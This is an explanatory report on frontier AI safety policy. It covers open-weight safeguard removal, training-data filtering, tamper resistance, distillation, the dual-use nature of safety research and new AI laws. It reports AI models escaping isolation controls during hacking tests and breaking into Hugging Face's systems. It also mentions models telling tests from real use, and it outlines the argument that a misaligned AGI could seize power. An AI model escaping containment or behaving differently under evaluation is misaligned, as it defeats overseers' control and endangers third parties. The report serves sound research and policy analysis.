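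Yet they view the change fairly favourably, because they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. As they see it, Anthropic had three choices. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and later use its exception, which would tempt it to argue that its added risk was small even if it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer other forms of accountability, which they consider the best choice.

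Promises that a company does not expect to keep can also distort its view of the danger. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had passed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Removing those consequences makes it easier to assess a model honestly. But they also gave the company an urgent reason to develop safeguards in time, and Anthropic credits the old policy with speeding up its work on filters.

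Anthropic replaced it with a published roadmap of safety goals, which the company describes as public targets and not hard commitments. Anthropic sets these goals and grades its own progress. Williams and Freund would have liked it to make more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for the roadmap. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. In April 2026, after their article, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. This partly addresses their complaint that the company assesses its own work.

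OpenAI showed that summer that a leading developer can slow down without waiting for its rivals. During internal hacking tests, its models had escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then stopped one kind of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It also stopped much of its research on Astra until the work could meet tougher security requirements. New monitoring required extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the models it watched.

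This was a much smaller sacrifice than the one Anthropic has in mind, an open-ended pause while rivals catch up and overtake it. OpenAI could also reduce the danger on its own, because its models had caused the break-in and better controls on them would prevent a repeat.

OpenAI has since asked other developers to join it in longer delays. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for leading developers to act together, with government backing, so that safety keeps pace with capability. OpenAI then proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on the news site ai-today.org. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but has not decided where to set the threshold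 or what a developer must do to pass.

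## Do safeguards survive when a model is copied?

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and account checks, and can undo its trained refusals. A developer can therefore keep every promise in its framework and still lose control of its safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that people have already adapted many open-weight models to disable their safeguards or perform harmful tasks.

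Mistakes are also harder to correct once a model has been copied. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month by late 2025, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

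### What a hosting site can do

Hugging Face hosts thousands of models without safeguards, so most people who want one do not have to make it themselves. According to Stokel-Walker, the site's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Models that have only had their refusals removed were not necessarily designed for any of these purposes, so it is unclear whether the policy bans most of them.

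Hugging Face has not enforced the policy consistently even in clearer cases. A month after it removed the version of GLM-5.3 marketed for cyberattacks, another version, described as built for offensive cybersecurity, was still available. Its creators claimed that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed one version and not the others.

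Stricter enforcement could make uncensored models harder to find. They are easy to count because their uploaders label them, but an uploader who expected a ban could drop the label. Lin and colleagues found it difficult to pick out uncensored models among the many models on sites like Hugging Face. Sokhansanj, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, had to search 8,608 collections of model files to study how people alter and redistribute models.

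Researchers are developing ways to identify a model from its weights, for example with hidden marks or by comparing it with models it may be based on. According to Casper and colleagues, ordinary modifications can make current marks undetectable, and tracing every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. A host can therefore make unprotected models harder to find, but it can't yet recognise all of them.

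### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A safeguard lasts longer if there is nothing in the weights to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by removing texts about dangerous biology from the data before training a model. Their filter had two stages:

1. A simple program searched each document for terms associated with dangerous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data, which settled the matter for about 92% of them.
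2. A small AI model, trained on about 198,000 examples, judged the remaining documents and removed those that seemed to be about dangerous topics and not ordinary biology.

The second stage used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version of the experiment, the researchers skipped that stage and removed every document the first stage had flagged. These made up between 8% and 9% of the documents and included many harmless texts.

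They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They trained some on filtered data and one on the full data, using the same amount of text for each.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is harmless to publish. On the standard version of this test, always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore discarded the questions that other AI models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side. In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

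The most important test was whether an attacker could put the knowledge back. The researchers retrained the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, adjusting the weights slightly in each of 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this, whereas the best earlier defences had failed after far less training. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the main defence the researchers used for comparison.

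In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not many. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, and Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Obtaining suitable texts may be a greater obstacle. The documents and questions used in these experiments cost over $200,000 to make, and they were only a harmless stand-in. Making a collection that taught real weapons work would require the help of willing experts.

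That obstacle would stop most amateurs, but a state laboratory already employs such experts. If it published the retrained model, nobody else would have to repeat the work.

### When somebody supplies the missing knowledge

A model can also use knowledge it never learned if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and asked them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary.

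It is unclear how much this weakens the protection. A person who can find the right paper could read it without a model, but much of an assistant's value comes from explaining what a novice can't follow. Casper and colleagues suspect that models, like people, are worse at searching the web for answers about a field they know nothing about, but they know of no test of this in large models.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to fix this weakness with circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Models with both defences mostly failed to use the summaries. However, no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the summary.

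Another idea was to teach the models false facts about dangerous biology, so that an attacker would have to correct the errors first. This didn't work, and the invented documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they made the models more familiar with the subject in general.

Filtering appears to do little against habits such as abusive language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Removing hacking knowledge is also a problem because the same knowledge helps people defend computers, and much of it overlaps with ordinary programming, one of the main things customers pay for. Bengio and colleagues point out that removing such abilities conflicts with developers' commercial aims.

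The results for biology may not carry over to the leading models either. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and could not hold a conversation. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's attempt to filter training data for gpt-oss was ineffective, though developers publish so little about their filters that it is hard to tell why.

Developers of closed models might benefit more. A company could train a model without dangerous knowledge, then connect it to a library of that knowledge only for researchers whose identities the company had checked. The model's ability to use supplied texts would then be an advantage.

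### Training a model to resist changes

Developers can also try to make refusals harder to remove. Tamper resistance is a safeguard's ability to withstand later changes to the weights. Some methods imitate an attack during training and reward the model for staying safe afterwards. Others, including circuit breaking, are meant to disrupt the processing that harmful answers depend on.

The inventors of such defences often report that their methods withstand harmful retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In other researchers' tests, the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. One reason for the difference is that inventors tend to test against a narrow range of attacks. A defence that stops one attack can fail against another, or against the same attack with slightly different settings.

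In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to make the tests fairer. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, usually trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack to find the most damaging one. They scored the results from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that answers harmful requests but has lost much of its ability is of little use to a criminal.

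Every model scored above 0.74 after the worst attack, including five with special defences. In a smaller trial of larger models, a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.93. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model's score on the knowledge test had already fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack, a loss few developers would accept for such a modest gain.

Some defences did better against a weaker attack, with short retraining and only 2% harmful data. After careful tuning, one of them reduced the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model but only to 0.41 on another, and full-strength attacks still defeated it. Current methods may therefore be more useful against accidental damage than against a determined attacker, who has no reason to use the weaker attack.

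*TamperBench* tested whether models keep refusing harmful requests, not whether they still lack the knowledge to answer them, so it does not contradict the results for data filtering. Most of the models it tested were also small. At least for biology, the evidence so far favours filtering the data before training over protecting refusals afterwards.

### The safety gap

If safeguards can be removed, the danger of releasing a model depends on what it can do without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

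Dombrowski and colleagues estimated a model's dangerous ability by multiplying the share of dangerous requests it agreed to answer by its accuracy on harmless questions about related science. It would be better to ask models real questions about weapons and have experts check the answers, but no such test was publicly available, and publishing one would be risky.

They applied this to Meta's Llama-3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy in biology rose with size from about 55% to 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. With safeguards, most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, but compliance was as high as 95% after the safeguards were removed. The table applies these two rates to the smallest and largest models to show how the gap grows.

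| Model size | Accuracy | Score with safeguards | Score without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

A developer that tested only the protected models would see almost no difference between them. Safety training had made the models more likely to refuse but no less capable, so the larger model could give much more dangerous help once its safeguards were removed. Removing the safeguards would make less difference to a model that had never learned the dangerous material.

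The scores are only a rough measure of ability. Guessing alone gives 25% accuracy on these questions, so the smallest model's score overstates its ability, and a model that can answer harmless questions may still fail at dangerous ones. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models showed the same pattern, but two model families are not enough to establish a general rule.

In September 2026, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known flaws in web browsers in 12% of attempts, according to Stokel-Walker. In separate tests, a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models now trail closed ones by only 4 to 7 months in hacking. The harm they could do without safeguards is therefore growing quickly.

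### Testing the worst case before release

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate this danger by training private versions of the model to be as dangerous as it could make them, as a well-equipped attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes two such versions. One was trained on tasks related to creating biological threats and could browse the web, and the other was trained on hacking exercises.

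OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions that the company wanted to answer:

- **Could an attacker raise the model to OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons or for hacking?** OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even its own advanced training methods had not achieved this. The altered models did worse than o3, a closed model that was itself below the threshold.
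- **Would the release significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology?** On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available, but not substantially.

These results contributed to the decision to release. The answer to the first question is more reassuring because it doesn't depend on what other developers have done. The answer to the second comes from comparing gpt-oss with models already available, which allows risk creep.

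Even a thorough test covers only the attacks known at the time. Training methods and search tools improve, and later attackers can apply them to weights that the developer cannot take back. Testing is also becoming less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

OpenAI's approach was still much better than the usual practice. Casper and colleagues examined the published reports on ten widely downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only the gpt-oss report described testing a deliberately altered model, and none mentioned training models to resist tampering. Developers may have done more than they reported, but outsiders cannot assess unreported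 work.

Earlier reports from other leading developers had similar gaps. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, Meta said it had assessed Llama for weapons risks but did not publish the methods or results. Alibaba reported how often Qwen-2.5 complied with requests about crime, apparently with the safeguards in place. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of R1.

There were signs of more caution in 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to run checks, because it thought the model was very good at exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with OpenAI's and Anthropic's permanent rules, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

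It is unclear whether Z.AI tested a version without safeguards during the two weeks. If it didn't, the delay gave defenders some time to prepare but did not answer the main question about an open release. A limited release is useful only if the developer is willing to change its plans based on what testers find.

Governments also test open-weight models, but often too late to affect the release. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) about three weeks after the weights came out. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and found mixed results on safeguards and security. A late test can still warn users and inform decisions about the next model.

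Some technical compromises would let developers share a model without releasing all of it. A developer could, for example, keep part of the model on its own servers and let users run the rest. Casper and colleagues describe these methods as possible steps towards full release. The methods are slower than running the whole model in one place, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden part.

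### Copying a model without its weights

Even when a model's weights are secret, a developer can reproduce some of its abilities through distillation, which trains another model to imitate its answers.

Companies commonly and legitimately use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to distill Claude. It warned that models built this way were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards.

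Part of this warning is certainly right, because the filters and account monitoring around Claude are separate from its answers and don't pass to a model trained on those answers. The new model could learn to refuse requests if its developer included Claude's refusals in the training data, but the developer could also leave them out.

There is less evidence about how distillation affects safety in practice. Casper and colleagues list it among the changes known to weaken a model's safety, and note that nobody has yet studied it as a deliberate attack on tamper-resistant models. Distillation can also strengthen safety. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment in which distilling small models on filtered data suppressed an unwanted ability in a way that was hard to reverse. The outcome depends largely on which answers the developer chooses to copy.

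Anthropic's account also has weaknesses. The company competes with the three it accused, and outsiders can't check the account records it relied on. Nobody can tell from the number of exchanges how much the other models improved or which abilities they gained. DeepSeek's models had weak safeguards in the US government's 2025 tests, but a company can neglect safeguards without copying anyone, and one that distils a model can still add its own safeguards.

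Critics also called Anthropic's complaint about copying hypocritical, because the company had trained Claude on books without their authors' permission. That is a fair challenge, but it doesn't affect whether the copies are safe.

Safeguards on the original model can limit what others distil from it. A filter that blocks answers about weapons also keeps those answers out of the data used to train the copy. Z.AI's failed attempt to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable suggests that such safeguards can work, although the company then turned to models with weaker ones.

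A distilled model's origin is hard to prove. Casper and colleagues report that distillation can remove the hidden marks that some developers put in their models, and that most methods for tracing a model's ancestry do not cover distillation. The original developer's best evidence is usually its own record of who queried the model and what they asked, but outsiders are less able to check this record than other evidence.

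## Who gains when a safety technique is copied?

People can copy not only a model but also a safety technique, usually from a published paper or code, and copying the technique can make everyone safer. A careless developer who would never spend a year inventing a way to prevent accidents might still install one if it took an afternoon. Publication also reaches developers the inventor has never heard of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards AI with human-level general ability, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Developers at any of these projects could read about a published technique, even though nobody could have negotiated with all 72.

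Careless developers are most likely to copy a method that also improves their product. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents are holding back sales, so even a company that cares only about money has a reason to install a published defence against hijacking. By contrast, the science of detecting images of child sexual abuse is fairly mature, and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt the tools. Publishing a better detector does little to protect children if companies already ignore the existing ones.

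The methods that spread most easily are therefore the ones that make AI more useful, including to people who want to do harm.

### When the owner means harm

The bad principal problem takes its name from economics, where a principal is someone on whose behalf another person acts. Training a model to do what its developer intends can protect society from the developer's customers, if the developer wants to stop them from misusing the model. But it doesn't protect society from a malicious developer, such as the totalitarian government that Guest and colleagues imagine. Such a government might be afraid to use an AI system until it is reliable.

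Some invented numbers show how the benefits and harms might compare. Suppose 20 careless developers each have a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in any year, which makes an average of 0.4 accidents a year. A published technique halves the risk, preventing 0.2 accidents a year. One malicious developer also attempts an attack every year, and 10% of these attempts succeed because its AI keeps making mistakes. The technique raises the success rate to 25%, which adds 0.15 successful attacks a year. If an attack and an accident are equally harmful, publication does slightly more good than harm. If an attack is twice as harmful, the extra attacks are as bad as 0.3 accidents a year, so publication does more harm than good.

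The result depends heavily on how likely the malicious developer was to work out the technique without help. If that chance was 60%, publication is responsible for only 40% of the increase in attacks, or 0.06 a year, and does more good than harm even if each attack is twice as bad as an accident.

Guest and colleagues still think alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend, can be very beneficial if governments keep powerful systems out of malicious hands, for example by controlling access to large computing clusters. They consider it even more important to limit who can obtain the weights of the most powerful models, since retraining a copy is far cheaper than building a new model.

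### When safety work speeds up AI

Safety research can also backfire without any malicious developer. Guest and colleagues call this the relative progress problem: some work on safety advances the abilities of AI more than it advances the safeguards. They describe several ways this could happen:

- **Money.** Training on human feedback made GPT-4 more useful. More customers were then willing to pay for it, which gave OpenAI more to spend on its next model.
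- **Research findings.** Work on understanding the inside of AI models helped inspire a method for handling longer texts.
- **Diverted funds.** Researchers who mainly want to build more capable AI can describe their projects as safety work to get grants.
- **Publicity.** Warnings that AI could be very dangerous also tell people that it could be very powerful. Concern about large-scale risks was part of the reason the founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic started their companies.

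The early version of GPT-4 that suggested assassinations shows how a developer could copy only the profitable half of a safety technique. It had been through the first round of training on human feedback, for helpfulness, but not the second, for harmlessness. OpenAI never planned to release that version, but a developer who copied only the first round would have a useful product without the training meant to protect other people.

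It is unclear how much safety research speeds up AI overall. Guest and colleagues suspect that accidental discoveries by safety researchers matter little, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable. They recommend that funders ask applicants to explain why a project would reduce risk in particular, then have critics look for weaknesses in the explanation. This would help, but experts often disagree about which projects do more for safety than for capabilities.

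### Is any technique safe in itself?

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024) argues that the safety of any technical advance depends on who uses it. For example, he says, an obedient AI will help its user write code for a dangerous AI, and a truthful AI will correctly answer the questions of someone building one. Tools for understanding AI models help developers work faster, which could intensify a race. He concludes that researchers need a social model, an explicit account of who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them.

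Critch also thinks advances in safety almost always speed up AI development, because companies quickly use them to improve their products. He therefore rejects the common division of research into work that makes AI safer and work that makes it more capable. He doesn't think faster development is always bad. If very advanced AI arrives later, it may have far more computing power available and improve more suddenly.

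Critch's examples show that people could misuse any of these techniques, but not that any of them does more harm than good. A technique could be worth publishing because most developers would use it well, even if a few would not. He offers no simple way to identify such techniques, and says that researchers have to think through each case.

One possible exception is an AI trained to promote human flourishing instead of obeying its owner. But people disagree about what flourishing is, and an owner who can retrain the AI can give it other aims.

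### Does alignment trade one danger for another?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine the problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that surpasses people at virtually every intellectual task. Their argument has three steps:

1. A misaligned AGI, whose goals differ from those its designers intended, might take control from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal.
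2. An aligned AGI would give enormous power to the people who control it, and they might use it to dominate everyone else.
3. People can't carry out a long plan through a system that won't follow it. Better alignment therefore reduces the danger of a takeover by AI but increases the danger of misuse.

Some philosophers doubt that a misaligned AGI would seek extreme power. They argue that more direct methods might serve its goals better, that trying to overpower humanity has drawbacks, and that the AGI might act on a collection of habits instead of pursuing a single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that overpowering humanity would have few drawbacks for a sufficiently superior AI, which could use more direct methods as well. They add that training might select for habits of seeking power because those habits are useful. Their reply about drawbacks depends on the assumption that AGI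 will be vastly more capable than people.

The danger of misuse depends on whom the AI is aligned with. An AGI that gave weight to the interests of everyone who matters morally would have no outsiders to exploit, so alignment does not by definition lead to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this, but they point out that whoever controls the AGI could use the same techniques to align it with someone else. An AGI might resist being misused, but many safety researchers want AI to accept correction from people, and an AI that lets a good owner change its goals would let a bad owner change them too. In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger describes a related choice between aligning AI with its developers, which could concentrate power in a few hands, and aligning it with its users, which could lead to something like anarchy.

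The trade-off also depends on the kind of alignment. An AI might be aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough to carry out a dictator's plans. Or it might share its owner's goals at the time of training and keep those goals after the owner's change. That would make it harder to misuse over a long period, but also harder to control.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that the trade-off is plausible but not inevitable. They call the matter speculative and don't estimate the size of the trade-off. They think some measures could reduce one danger without increasing the other. Making a model's behaviour more stable could stop users from manipulating it with unusual requests, although a stable model with bad goals would keep those goals. Outside risk assessments before release and less intense competition could reduce both dangers.

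### Four techniques compared

**Training on human feedback** gives a careless developer a more helpful product, which also refuses some harmful requests if the developer includes the second round. A malicious developer can reward whatever behaviour it likes. Anthropic developed a cheaper version, constitutional AI, in which an AI model provides the feedback instead of people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that its inventors acknowledged this also makes it easier to "train pernicious systems". Researchers published the basic method for training on human feedback in 2017, so it can no longer be kept secret.

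**Interpretability** is the study of what happens inside an AI model. It could help a careless developer discover that a model is deceiving people, but this protects people only if the developer looks for deception and acts on what they find. A developer might also adopt it for commercial reasons, since it could help meet legal requirements to explain an AI's decisions. A malicious developer can use knowledge of a model's internal processing to change its behaviour. One method that can make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power can also do the opposite. This method requires access to the model's inner workings, so ordinary chatbot users can't use it, but anyone with the weights can.

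**Harmful-content classifiers** identify what a filter should block. A careless developer can easily add one because the main model doesn't need retraining. A malicious developer has no reason to block its own requests, but *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how making classifiers freely available can still be dangerous. The makers of Grover, an AI that wrote fake news articles, also built a detector for its articles. When they removed the articles it caught, the rest were harder to detect, unless they retrained the detector on many new examples. An attacker with a copy of a classifier can similarly practise in private until something gets through. Someone collecting texts about weapons might also use a classifier to find them. A developer could avoid some of this danger by publishing the method but keeping the finished classifier private.

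**Dangerous-capability tests** measure whether a model can, for example, help with a cyberattack. They can alert a careless developer to a danger it had not noticed, but this doesn't help if the developer releases the model anyway. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that someone trying to build a dangerous model could use the same tests to measure progress. Testers also look for ways to get the best performance from a model, and the methods they find can be used to improve it. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some models. Sharing the software that runs the tests, without the sensitive questions or these methods, avoids much of the problem.

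Classifiers offer the best balance if the finished versions stay private, because a malicious developer gains little from knowing how to build a filter. But classifiers improve a product less than human feedback does, so careless developers have less reason to copy them.

### When publication helps attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI initially withheld in its full version in 2019 because people might use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics borrowed an argument from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe think this works well for software because the maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to everyone automatically. Other weaknesses are much harder to repair, such as one in master-key systems. In 2003 a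 researcher revealed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete solution was to replace the locks.

Many weaknesses that AI exploits cannot be fixed by sending out an update. For example, criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone took advantage of people's habit of recognising each other by voice.

Before publishing, researchers should ask whether attackers and defenders would each get the knowledge anyway, and whether each could use it. They should also ask whether a good defence exists and how much it would cost to spread. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in the "Goldilocks zone".

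Many careless developers are probably in this zone for safety techniques, because they could install one but would not invent it. If the only malicious developers are government laboratories that could invent the technique themselves, publishing it mainly helps the careless ones. The balance is less favourable if small criminal groups could use it too. AI coding agents probably bring more people into the zone by helping them implement papers they could not have implemented alone. They may also take some experts out of it by helping them make the discovery themselves.

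Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research increases misuse in a significant share of cases. They considered AI research in general, not safety techniques, and left out the other benefits of open science. They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, which is the substitution argument applied to papers. If every group accepted it, none would hold anything back. They suggest that researchers ask what they would want the whole field to do.

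One compromise is to share sensitive findings only with trusted groups that work on safeguards. Guest and colleagues suggest this for research that could also speed up dangerous capabilities, but they acknowledge that it makes the findings harder for other scientists to check. It would probably also exclude careless developers, who may need the findings most.

### What rivals can share

Governments have sometimes given safety technology to their enemies. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons. The devices also did not make bombs more destructive. Methods for training an AI to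 follow instructions are harder to share safely, because a more obedient AI may also be a better weapon.

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas in which rivals such as the United States and China might cooperate. They consider the risk that cooperation will advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give a partner a chance for sabotage.

| Area | Example | Main difficulty | How hard is cooperation? |
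|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors might learn secrets, or a partner might build in a way to cheat | Less hard |
| Shared procedures | A common definition of an AI incident | A country might shape the rules to suit itself | Less hard |
| Shared infrastructure | A computing cluster for safety research | A partner might use it to build more capable AI | Harder |
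| Tests of AI models | Measuring a model's hacking ability | The tests might reveal secrets or help a rival improve its model | Harder |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had contributors from American and Chinese developers, is more optimistic about tests. It lists some risk evaluations among the "areas of mutual interest", where competitors can work together while giving up little, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. The two assessments are compatible if rivals choose their tests carefully, since a realistic test of attacks on a country's power grid might reveal military secrets but a test for false or biased answers does not.

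Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if attempts to restrict the most advanced AI fail. Whoever first builds AI far more capable than people would then be more likely to know how to align it. Each government has a selfish reason to want this, since a rival's uncontrolled AI could threaten its own people too. But a government that fears losing the race may not use the shared method.

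## Can laws and agreements make safeguards compulsory?

A government can force AI developers to use safeguards, a power that a careful developer doesn't have over its rivals. By early December 2026, the European Union and two American states had passed laws that require some AI companies to take precautions. Efforts to require precautions across the whole United States had produced a voluntary agreement and a blocked bill.

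| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Maximum penalty | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable general models | Developers who offer such a model in the EU, wherever they are | Tests, measures against serious risks, security, incident reports | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Most developers of smaller models and most people who modify a model |
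| EU ban on nudification apps | Suppliers and professional users | No AI tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent | 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | Private users, and anonymous suppliers whom nobody can trace |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | A published safety framework that the company follows, incident reports | $1 million per violation | Smaller companies and smaller models |
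| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same companies | Much the same, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Much the same as in California |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | None | Everyone else, and any signatory that changes its mind |
| Senate bill for mandatory reviews | Nobody, because it did not pass | Government access to new models 45 days before release | None in force | Everyone |

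### Europe's rules

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the potential for large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt it. The duties began in August 2025, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers who break them.

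A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail what developers should do. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code or by some other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the Code encourages developers of open-weight models, which are hard to monitor after release, to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and user warnings.

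The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. This exemption will cover more models as open-weight ones improve. Google's own policy has a similar exception.

A developer can also skip outside evaluation for a model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have passed the Code's full risk assessment, and the developer must know it well enough to compare the two models. A careless rival's latest release would not qualify, so the Code is much stricter than the competitor clauses in companies' own policies.

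The ban on nudification apps has no computing threshold, because it concerns a single kind of harm. An amendment to the AI Act added the ban after the Grok scandal, and the Commission announced that it had begun to apply on 2 December 2026. It also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. A general image editor can stay on the market if its maker takes reasonable measures to prevent such pictures, so companies that had left out this safeguard must now add it by law. The ban also applies to tools that are given away, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned practices. It is too early to tell how many people who share these tools will comply.

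### State laws in America

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. If a developer of such a model has revenue above $500 million, it must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

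SB 53 turns a company's safety promises into legal obligations, but the company still decides what to promise. It can weaken its safety framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also keep a clause that lets it relax a safeguard when a rival is less careful.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could owe up to $600 million for breaking the European rules, but only $1 million for each violation in California. The reports may matter more, because they give regulators information that companies could otherwise keep private.

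New York's RAISE Act resembles the Californian law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state requires a model to pass a government test before release.

### The accord and the blocked bill

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks:

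1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. A separate team inside the company checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

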